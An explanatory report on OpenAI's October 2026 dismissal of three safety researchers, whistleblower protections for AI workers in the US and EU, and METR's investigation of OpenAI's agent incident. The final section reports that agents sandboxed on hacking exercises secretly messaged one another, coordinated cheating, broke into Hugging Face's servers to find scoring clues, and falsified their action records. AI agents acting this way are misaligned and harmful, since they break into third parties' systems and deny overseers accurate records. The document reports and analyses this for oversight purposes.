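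A search for a leaker makes such discoveries more likely, and AI tools like the special version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team reportedly built make the search less work. An investigator supplies the published article, the model looks for internal files and conversations containing the same facts, and the company's access records show who could have opened them. Before such tools, a person had to read through the material, which limited how often companies ran such searches. The accounts of the September investigation describe meetings and phone checks but do not indicate whether OpenAI used the tool.

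A list of people who had access to a leaked document does little to identify who leaked it. In a hypothetical case, 200 employees could open the document and one of them passed it on. Twenty of them talk regularly with outside researchers, and the company estimates that each of these twenty is five times as likely to be the source as each of the other 180. The chance that the leaker is among the twenty is then 36%, but the chance for each of them is less than 2%. If the company checks all twenty phones and the 63% figure holds, it will find unrelated breaches by about 13 people. It could truthfully cite those breaches to dismiss any of the 13 without knowing who leaked the document.

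The investigation in the October case reportedly began with the article about Astra, but the reasons Korbak and Wang say they were given for their dismissal concern METR and an executive's inbox. An honest investigator who came across a second offence could hardly ignore it, but a manager looking for grounds to dismiss them would produce the same record.

### What would tell the explanations apart

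The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated comparable staff. If engineers who discussed work in disappearing messages, or opened an email meant for an executive, also lost their jobs, the company's account becomes much stronger. If they only received a reminder about policy, it becomes much weaker. The House Democrats did not directly address this comparison when they asked whether OpenAI had fired others for raising safety concerns, though their question could uncover more people with the same complaint. A list of everyone who broke the information rules over the past two years, with the penalty each received, would be more useful.

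Korbak and his colleagues say that they did not give the news of their dismissal to the media. If so, somebody else gave a newspaper the details of a confidential personnel matter. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI looked equally hard for that person, and whether it asked anybody to unlock a phone.

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the three researchers describe unwritten norms and policies still under development. A dated copy of the rules and any guidance Korbak had for dealing with METR would show which account is closer to the truth. The managers Balesni consulted could also say what they approved. It would be a bad sign if OpenAI wrote or reinterpreted a rule after the conduct, or if everyone on the team broke the rule with their managers' knowledge.

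Timing is less helpful for judging motive here than it often is. An investigation that starts soon after a leak fits OpenAI's account. But the dismissals came about a month after METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and less than three weeks after Altman publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The three had been campaigning on monitorability for longer than that, so a dismissal on almost any date would have been close to something they had done for safety.

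Courts often treat a change in an employer's explanation as a sign of pretext. OpenAI's explanation has stayed much the same since 1 October, which counts modestly in its favour, but it has also stayed vague, and a vague explanation is easy to keep consistent. Employers have ordinary reasons to say little in public about a dismissal, such as privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but these do not explain why Korbak, by his account, was given an explanation only orally.

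### Earlier disputes of the same kind

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before, dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, as The Information reported in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* shows how quickly people fill in a missing explanation. Nobody outside the company knew what the two had supposedly leaked, but the article suggested they fitted the profile for a well-known leak about a project called Q*.

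Aschenbrenner later gave a different account. He said the official reason for his firing was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI pointed to only one line in it, about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner had also written a memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security, and it reached members of the board. He says OpenAI told him this memo was why the outcome was "a firing and not a warning".

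If OpenAI did tell him this, his case is the clearest example of a breach and a grievance both contributing to a dismissal, because the company itself would have named the factor that turned a warning into a dismissal. But Aschenbrenner is the only source for the statement. Mowshowitz had seen no denial, but that does not confirm it. In the October dispute, the case supports OpenAI's claim that sharing internal material with outside researchers was a known offence there, but also Wang's remark that the three were not the first people to be pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

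Timnit Gebru and Google disagree about whether she was dismissed. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would discuss a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper fell short of the company's standards and had been submitted too late for proper review. Several colleagues answered that Google often cleared papers at short notice. This evidence about comparable staff undermined Google's explanation more than any argument about the paper's quality did.

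A smaller dispute at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was about whether the information was secret at all. Benjamin De Kraker resigned in February 2025 after posting a personal ranking of AI models for coding that mentioned the unreleased Grok 3. He said xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job, because it considered the model's existence confidential. Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public. De Kraker wasn't raising a safety concern, so this wasn't retaliation in the sense used here, but it shows that a company can apply a confidentiality rule to information that is already public when it dislikes what an employee has written.

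### The case for keeping secrets

OpenAI has serious reasons to police its information. On about 30 September, a day before the news of the dismissals, its staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, hid it there to record confidential discussions. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say he had communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family and was days away from a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and they do not connect Alfozan with the three researchers.

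If these claims are true, a developer has to assume that some of its employees may be working for someone else, so it cannot let even well-meaning employees decide for themselves which technical details are safe to share. Notes on a model's design could be equally valuable to a rival or a foreign government whether they come from a safety nonprofit's unprotected laptop or from OpenAI. Disappearing messages also prevent a security team from working out afterwards what was leaked. On this view, OpenAI's statement that it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust" is reasonable.

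This argument supports strict rules about information better than it supports these dismissals. Tighter control over conversations with METR would not have kept a recorder out of a conference room. OpenAI had also chosen to give METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face incident, so it needed to tell its staff what they could discuss with the visitors. The three researchers asked for this guidance in their letter, and a security team should want it too. An approved list of outside contacts, with a record of what each employee sends them, would make real leaks easier to trace and give a careful employee evidence to cite when accused.

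### The effect on colleagues

The direct evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from the people dismissed. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that their former co-workers had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. Wang told remaining staff that if they raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next, without being told why". The three presumably still hear from friends at OpenAI, but they have an interest in making the damage look large. Forlini, however, said OpenAI's staff were still arguing about the dismissals, so at least some were still willing to talk.

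The dismissals probably had some effect of this kind. An employee who does not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal has to raise their estimate of the probability of punishment, p in the earlier calculation, for every conversation. OpenAI's silence about its reasons therefore adds to the fear, even if it had a good reason in each case and kept quiet out of consideration for the people involved.

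The easiest response for a worried employee is to keep the job and become less helpful to outsiders. For example, when an evaluator asks why a test result looks odd, an employee who knows the answer might refer the question to the legal department. The employee hasn't refused to cooperate, and the evaluator may never learn that they knew the answer. Altman's promise of access similar to an employee's would then be worth much less, because employees learn much of what they know by asking colleagues.

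## Whistleblower laws for AI workers in the United States and the European Union

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 may have no whistleblower statute to rely on, because the dispute is partly about what they told private safety groups. Each whistleblower statute specifies who may speak, about what and to whom, and an employee who doesn't meet all three conditions can lawfully be fired, even if she spoke in good faith. California has had a law written for AI workers since January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, and a US federal bill is pending in Congress.

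### How a retaliation claim works

American lawmakers mostly copy the employee provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed it after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron, where, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall, a "corporate code of silence" had kept insiders quiet. A claim under the act goes like this:

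1. The worker shows that she reasonably believed she was reporting one of the frauds or securities violations on the act's list. She can turn out to be wrong, as long as someone with her training and the same facts could have believed it too.
2. She shows that she told a protected recipient, meaning a federal agency, Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate.
3. She shows that her employer knew or suspected this and then punished her.
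4. She shows that the disclosure was a contributing factor. It must be more likely than not that it played some part in the punishment.
5. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing if she had said nothing.

A worker who wins can get her job back, along with lost pay, interest and legal costs. She has to complain to the Department of Labor first, within 180 days, and can go to federal court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide.

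In *Murray v. UBS Securities*, decided in February 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the fourth step does not require a whistleblower to prove retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor soon recommended cutting Murray's job or moving him to the trading desk, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012, citing cost reductions. A jury sided with Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required him to prove retaliatory intent.

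A worker does not have to show that anyone acted out of ill will. Her manager may like her and sincerely think that someone who keeps raising the same complaint would be happier elsewhere. She has still proved her part of the case if she shows that the complaint contributed to the decision against her.

The choice of legal test can change the outcome of a case. Suppose a jury thinks it 70% likely that a worker's disclosure played some part in her dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. If she had to prove that she would have kept her job but for the disclosure, she would lose, because the chance of that is only 40%. Under the contributing-factor test she would win, because 70% is more than half and the company's 60% is well short of clear and convincing evidence. Courts give no percentage for that standard, but 75% is a reasonable guess.

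The test therefore suits cases where the employee did break a rule. The employer has to show that it would have dismissed her for the breach alone, so it has a strong reason to produce in court the records on comparable staff that it might refuse to publish.

Claims under this test can still be slow and expensive. In February 2025, thirteen years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that tended to affect the decision "in any way". The original judgment had awarded Murray about $900,000, plus about $1.8 million for his lawyers.

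### How often workers win

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined every Sarbanes-Oxley decision the Department of Labor made in the act's first three years. Workers won 3.6% of the cases that the department's investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to its administrative judges. Moberly found that officials had read the act narrowly and sometimes misapplied it.

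*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, cites a 2010 letter from two senators who had written the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 claims, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended Sarbanes-Oxley that year to cover subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

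These figures predate those repairs and the *Murray* ruling. They also leave out settlements, which may resolve many of the stronger cases. An AI worker's chance of winning today is probably better than 3.6%, but it may still be low.

In the earlier calculation, the hypothetical tester faced a 50% chance of losing $600,000, and her expected benefit from speaking was $120,000. A 3.6% chance of $400,000 in compensation lowers her expected loss from $300,000 to $292,800, which is still far more than the expected benefit. Her chance of winning would have to exceed 90% before compensation alone persuaded her to speak. A statute of this kind would help her, if at all, mainly by deterring her employer from punishing her.

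### California's SB 53

California's law applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower provisions protect only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The full text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

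The hypothetical tester fits this definition, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have fit it. The definition does not mention contractors. An older and broader California statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government or inside the company, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

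A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of two things. The first is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm also has to come about in one of these ways:

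- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. LawAI objected that an early draft would not cover a model giving terrorists very effective guidance on conventional explosives, and the enacted text appears to have the same gap. It would usually not cover concerns about child safety either. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of raising such concerns and objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

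The other thing she can report is a violation of the act's transparency rules. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking a promise in the framework therefore violates state law, and an employee can report the violation without showing that anybody is in danger. If the tester's company had promised not to release a model with the results she found, she could base her report on that promise. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

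The California act protects a covered employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. Strangely, the list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents, including from members of the public. An employee who reports a violation to that office can rely on section 1102.5 for protection, but an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule would be safer going to the attorney general.

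Developers above the $500 million threshold must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. The person who reports gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's actions. Officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter. If an employee accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company need not show that person the report, but the others must still see it. This should make it harder for middle managers to suppress a concern, although the company still investigates the report and decides what to do about it.

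If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue under the contributing-factor test, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She can also ask for an injunction, which could keep her in her job while the case continues. To get one, she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. However, the company can still dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim, so the parties will probably argue about what counts as unrelated.

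The act does not expressly provide for damages, although remedies under other laws remain available. Its fines of up to $1 million apply to failures to publish, report or follow the framework, not to retaliation. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for staff on secret government work. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch", which seems a fair description of its whistleblower protections. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly anonymised information on employees' reports, which may give the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

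### The federal bill, S. 1792

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect many more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, whatever the size of its models. The engineer in the earlier hypothetical, whose firm ran a chatbot built on someone else's model, would have no protection under SB 53's special rules but could seek it under this bill.

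The bill also covers more subjects. A worker could report a security weakness that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger, as long as the danger is specific and substantial and threatens national security or the public's health or safety. Reports could go to a regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general or Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with power to act. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Grassley's office, quotes a letter in which advocacy groups supporting the bill stressed that past whistleblowers had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

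The wording about responding appropriately is a weakness. Gitau and colleagues point out that a worker would have to show both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure. Possibly worse, the bill, read literally, might not protect the conversation a sensible company would most want the tester to have, when she first tells her manager about the biological weapon result, because the company has not yet had time to respond.

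The procedure follows Sarbanes-Oxley. A worker first complains to the Department of Labor, which applies rules from an aviation whistleblower statute, including the contributing-factor test. If the Department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, the worker can go to court. A worker who wins gets reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. No employment contract can waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

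The bill generally gives a worker six years from the retaliation, or three from discovering the facts, to go to court. But she must first complain to the department, and the aviation statute allows only 90 days for that. A judge could rule that a worker who waited a year was too late. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this problem by stating its own deadline for complaints, and the bill could do the same with one added sentence.

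The U.S. Senate received the bill on 15 May 2025 and referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. More than a year later, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page tracking the bill, still showed no further action. In June 2026 its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, also has a section on retaliation. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass these proposals. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced.

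### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois have general statutes that protect reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking, an important advantage over California's. New York's Labor Law section 740 covers workers, including independent contractors, who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Illinois statute uses almost the same phrase and requires a good-faith belief, according to LawAI. Illinois should therefore be grouped with New York, which Sayidali and colleagues name as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of violations.

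The states' new frontier AI laws mainly add to what a worker can report as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most frontier researchers work in California, but an employee in Chicago who learned that her company had misled its auditor could then explain her case much more easily than one who had to argue about how dangerous a model was.

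### The EU directive and Article 87 of the AI Act

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019 and gave member states until December 2021 to write it into national law. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has added breaches of that act to the list.

Besides employees, the directive covers contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees, job applicants, former staff, and people working for a company's suppliers. It also protects "facilitators", who help someone to report in confidence, and colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish instead. It counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation, so it could help an evaluator who works for the developer under such a contract.

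A worker in the European Union also has less to prove than one in the United States. She needs to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Suppose the evidence makes it 40% likely that her report played any part in her dismissal. An American claim would fail at the fourth step, while a European employer would still have to justify the dismissal. But the directive does not require clear and convincing evidence, so an employer that reaches this stage might find its case easier to prove in Europe.

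To be protected in the EU, a worker must report a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules. Reporting a danger is not enough on its own. This limit matters less for the most capable models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, without adequate safeguards, would therefore probably be a breach.

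A worker in the European Union may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. One suitable authority for reports of AI Act breaches is the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It opened an encrypted, anonymous channel in November 2025, which Gitau and colleagues call the world's first AI-specialised whistleblowing channel. Article 87 of the AI Act did not protect people who used the channel before August 2026, though other EU rules, such as those on product safety, would have protected some of them.

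The directive also protects some people who go public. It covers a person who first reported to an authority, directly or after trying the company, and saw no appropriate action in the time allowed. It also covers someone with reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it, for example because the authority is colluding with the company. The Right to Warn letter called for similar protection, but under the directive a court decides afterwards whether the official route had failed.

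A member state's law protects only people whose work it governs, and most people who build frontier models work outside the EU. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but a French or German court will not readily stop a Californian employer from dismissing her. The AI Office is also not one of SB 53's protected recipients, so reporting to the regulator with the most detailed rules for her employer's models could leave her with less protection than reporting to the state attorney general.

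### One researcher under three regimes

The table applies each route to the hypothetical tester. She has good evidence that the model her managers intend to release gives expert-level help with a biological weapon that could injure hundreds of people. In the American columns, she works in San Francisco. In the European column, she does the same job in the company's Paris office, and the release would breach the AI Act.

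| She tells | California SB 53 | S. 1792, if enacted | EU directive and Article 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected once she reasonably believes the company has failed to respond; doubtful before then | Protected, most safely through the official internal channel |
| A regulator | Protected at the state attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected at a national authority or the AI Office, without telling the company first |
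| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected, unless the company has made the evaluator part of its reporting channel |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only if she meets the conditions for going public |

An AI worker is safer reporting a test result to an attorney general's hotline than to an outside evaluator, even though talking to evaluators may be part of her job and an evaluator would understand the result better than most officials. A company could solve this without waiting for new legislation by naming an outside evaluator as an official recipient of whistleblower reports. The EU's whistleblower directive already lets companies hire third parties to run their internal reporting channels.

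Her protection depends on her role as well as on whom she tells. If she were a contractor in San Francisco, or an engineer on another team who came across the test results by chance, every entry in the SB 53 column would become "not protected", but the results under S. 1792 and the directive would not change.

An American researcher must also worry about trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but LawAI notes that the disclosure must be solely for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. If she reports a danger that breaks no law and includes details of how the model works, this immunity may not cover her. S. 1792 might not protect her either, because it covers only a "lawful act". Her lawyer would probably advise her to find a violation, such as a breach of the company's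 framework, and report that alongside the danger.

### Proposed repairs

Gitau and colleagues support S. 1792 and propose a long list of amendments, two of which are simple. One would delete the words about failing to respond, leaving the standard that has covered federal employees for decades. The other would add breaches of state AI law. Without this second change, the federal act would not protect a worker who reports a breach of SB 53, although states have written most of the rules that now apply to her employer.

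They also want to cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include staff of outside evaluators. They argue that a researcher at an evaluator has no protection against the developer because she works for someone else. The bill does appear to protect her if the evaluator dismisses her to keep a developer happy, because it forbids any employer to punish its own staff for reporting an AI violation, even one committed by another company. It does not help if the developer ends the evaluator's access. *Lawson* supports only part of the amendment, since the workers in that case were suing their own employers.

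S. 1792 would stop a company from using a contract to override a whistleblower's rights, but it would not forbid the company from writing such a contract. An employee who has not yet spoken up may not know that a clause is void. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter reporting for this reason. Senator Coons gave the same concern as a motive for the bill in his office's *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The proposed fix is to make the obstructive clause itself an offence, as does the SEC rule on which the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit terms was based. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

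SB 53 already does some of this by barring developers from adopting policies or contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. But the employee still has to learn her rights and go to court, whereas the SEC can look for unlawful contracts on its own. Congress would do well to combine the federal bill's wider coverage with a regulator that checks contracts.

Another problem is that the bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues report median self-described pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, of which 44–57% is equity. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for one lost year would be roughly $479,000 to $624,000. That is about what the engineer would have earned anyway, so the doubling would do little more than replace the lost equity. If the shares had risen sharply, or if she had lost several years' worth, she would receive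 much less than she had lost. Stating in the bill that back pay includes equity would settle the question before a court had to.

Workers on visas have even less time. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. Under S. 1792, she might have to leave the country four months before she could take her case to court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work while her complaint is pending, and allowing courts to issue injunctions like those in SB 53. The aviation procedure already lets the Department of Labor order reinstatement before a case is over, but only after an investigation, which may be too late for someone with 60 days.

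They also propose protection for workers who go public, on conditions close to the EU's, and both criminal and civil penalties for retaliation. The civil penalty could reach 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. In the earlier example, where a dismissal was worth $1 million to the company, a penalty above $4 million was enough to deter it. A cap well below 1% might therefore deter most companies, though silencing an employee who could delay a major product launch would be worth much more than $1 million.

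### Trade secrets, bad faith and cost

The trade secret objection to the Right to Warn letter also applies to statutes. LawAI adds that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. The objection is much weaker when the law protects only reports to a regulator that keeps them confidential. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. The objection is strongest against Gitau and colleagues' proposal on going public, which excludes classified information but not technical details that could help someone build a weapon. The proposal should exclude those details too.

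Bad-faith claims are also a reasonable worry. An engineer who expects to lose his job for poor work might file a safety report so that any later dismissal looks like retaliation. Another amendment, proposed by Gitau and colleagues, would make this more tempting by having courts presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California law already does in many employment cases. An employer could still rebut the presumption with performance reviews written before the report, and a worker who did not reasonably believe what he reported would have no claim. The directive goes further by requiring member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. Moberly's figures suggest that American officials have been much more likely to reject good claims than to accept bad ones, but the employer pays for its defence even when it wins.

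The cost objection is stronger against S. 1792 than against SB 53. SB 53 applies to a few rich companies and mainly requires them to post notices, run a reporting channel and answer reports, which they can easily afford. S. 1792 has no minimum company size and defines artificial intelligence very broadly, so a ten-person firm using machine learning could face the same double back pay as Google. A small employer might settle a weak claim to avoid legal fees like those in *Murray*. Congress could exempt the smallest firms from the doubling, or let the Department of Labor dismiss plainly hopeless complaints early, as it can under the aviation procedure. Neither change would weaken protections for the staff of frontier developers.

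Rewards are harder to design for AI than for securities fraud. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the money its cases bring in, but SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, and a 30% share of that would be $300,000. The tester gives her report a 40% chance of succeeding, so a $300,000 reward for success would double her expected benefit to $240,000. She would still stay silent, because her expected loss is $300,000. And a dangerous release that breaks no law produces no fine to share. To reward reports of such releases, a legislature would have to pay from a separate fund, and someone would have to decide how much a warning was worth when the disaster had not happened.

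## METR's investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Whistleblower laws offer little protection to outside evaluators, who have no job at the developer to lose but cannot do their work unless the developer gives them access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine a serious failure of its AI agents. Both evaluators were candid about the terms of their access and about how wanting to be invited back had affected them.

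In July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, many of them impossible to solve in the intended way. Its agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and got into its servers, mainly looking for clues about how the exercises were scored. Some also falsified parts of the records of their actions. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

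### What OpenAI and the evaluators agreed

After OpenAI admitted the attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and open the worst ones to deeper investigation, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

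The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed, such as what the agents' reasoning was and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

Under the agreement, METR could not examine similar incidents during training, which went back to May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. The agreement also did not cover three topics METR had proposed, including how the behaviour had arisen in training.

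Within those limits, the evaluators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran the other 5% of the agents, did most of the analysis. METR found errors in its work and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators, which is a more serious weakness than most of the limits OpenAI imposed.

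OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, except a general account of the scope and terms. It cut details of how the main model was trained and used. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. In return, METR could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and it wrote that OpenAI had not.

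### How the evaluators got more data

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The evaluators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and received about 200. They still could not draw confident conclusions and said so in their draft. On 3 August they proposed a much fuller set of data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble.

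On its second visit, METR measured how much it was missing. It drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check and put that share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then invited METR back and gave it about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which METR already had. METR estimated that the agents in its final set had written well over 95% of the messages.

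The evaluators learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their transcripts. If the evaluators had stopped after two days, they would have missed this, one of their main findings. Their right to describe the gaps in what they had seen probably helped persuade OpenAI to supply the rest, because it would otherwise have faced a public report that investigators had seen a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI also deserves credit, since nothing obliged it to do so.

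### The New York Times report and Senator Blumenthal's letter

On 3 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation, allowed access to only one week of data and limited other access. Senator Richard Blumenthal repeated this account in a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had refused any requests from METR and Redwood, why it had limited the period the data covered, and whether METR and Redwood had received unrestricted logs for the whole operation. He asked for answers by 24 September.

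Blumenthal asked about the period because researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. He asked whether METR and Redwood had received data about that site.

METR's account supports most of the newspaper's. The official period was 18 days, but the data covered about a week. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives 7–13 July as the period OpenAI had defined. "Dictated" is a little strong, because the agreement was built mostly on METR's questions and OpenAI twice widened the data under it. Still, METR could only accept OpenAI's dates or withdraw.

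OpenAI had already explained the dates to METR. A model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates are sensible limits for studying that attack but poor ones for finding out how far the agents went. METR had also defended the exercise before the senator wrote, standing by its conclusions on the seven questions and calling the investigation an excellent precedent.

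The larger problem is how other people use a narrow investigation. In August, Texas congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incidents. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August left out the logs and pointed instead to sources such as the METR and Redwood assessment. That assessment could not be used to answer questions about anything after 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the evaluators' work more carefully, as an assessment of how the models behaved during the incident. It names the security company CrowdStrike as one of the advisers that checked OpenAI's key findings.

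### Why access works as pressure

METR wrote in a footnote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The evaluators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They said this had influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but not their substantive conclusions.

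This did not require anyone at OpenAI to threaten them. Before writing a report, an evaluator knows that the developer decides whether to give it access, can limit what it sees, and can choose not to invite it back. It also knows that the developer does not have to give a reason, and that it could hardly prove the reason was a critical report.

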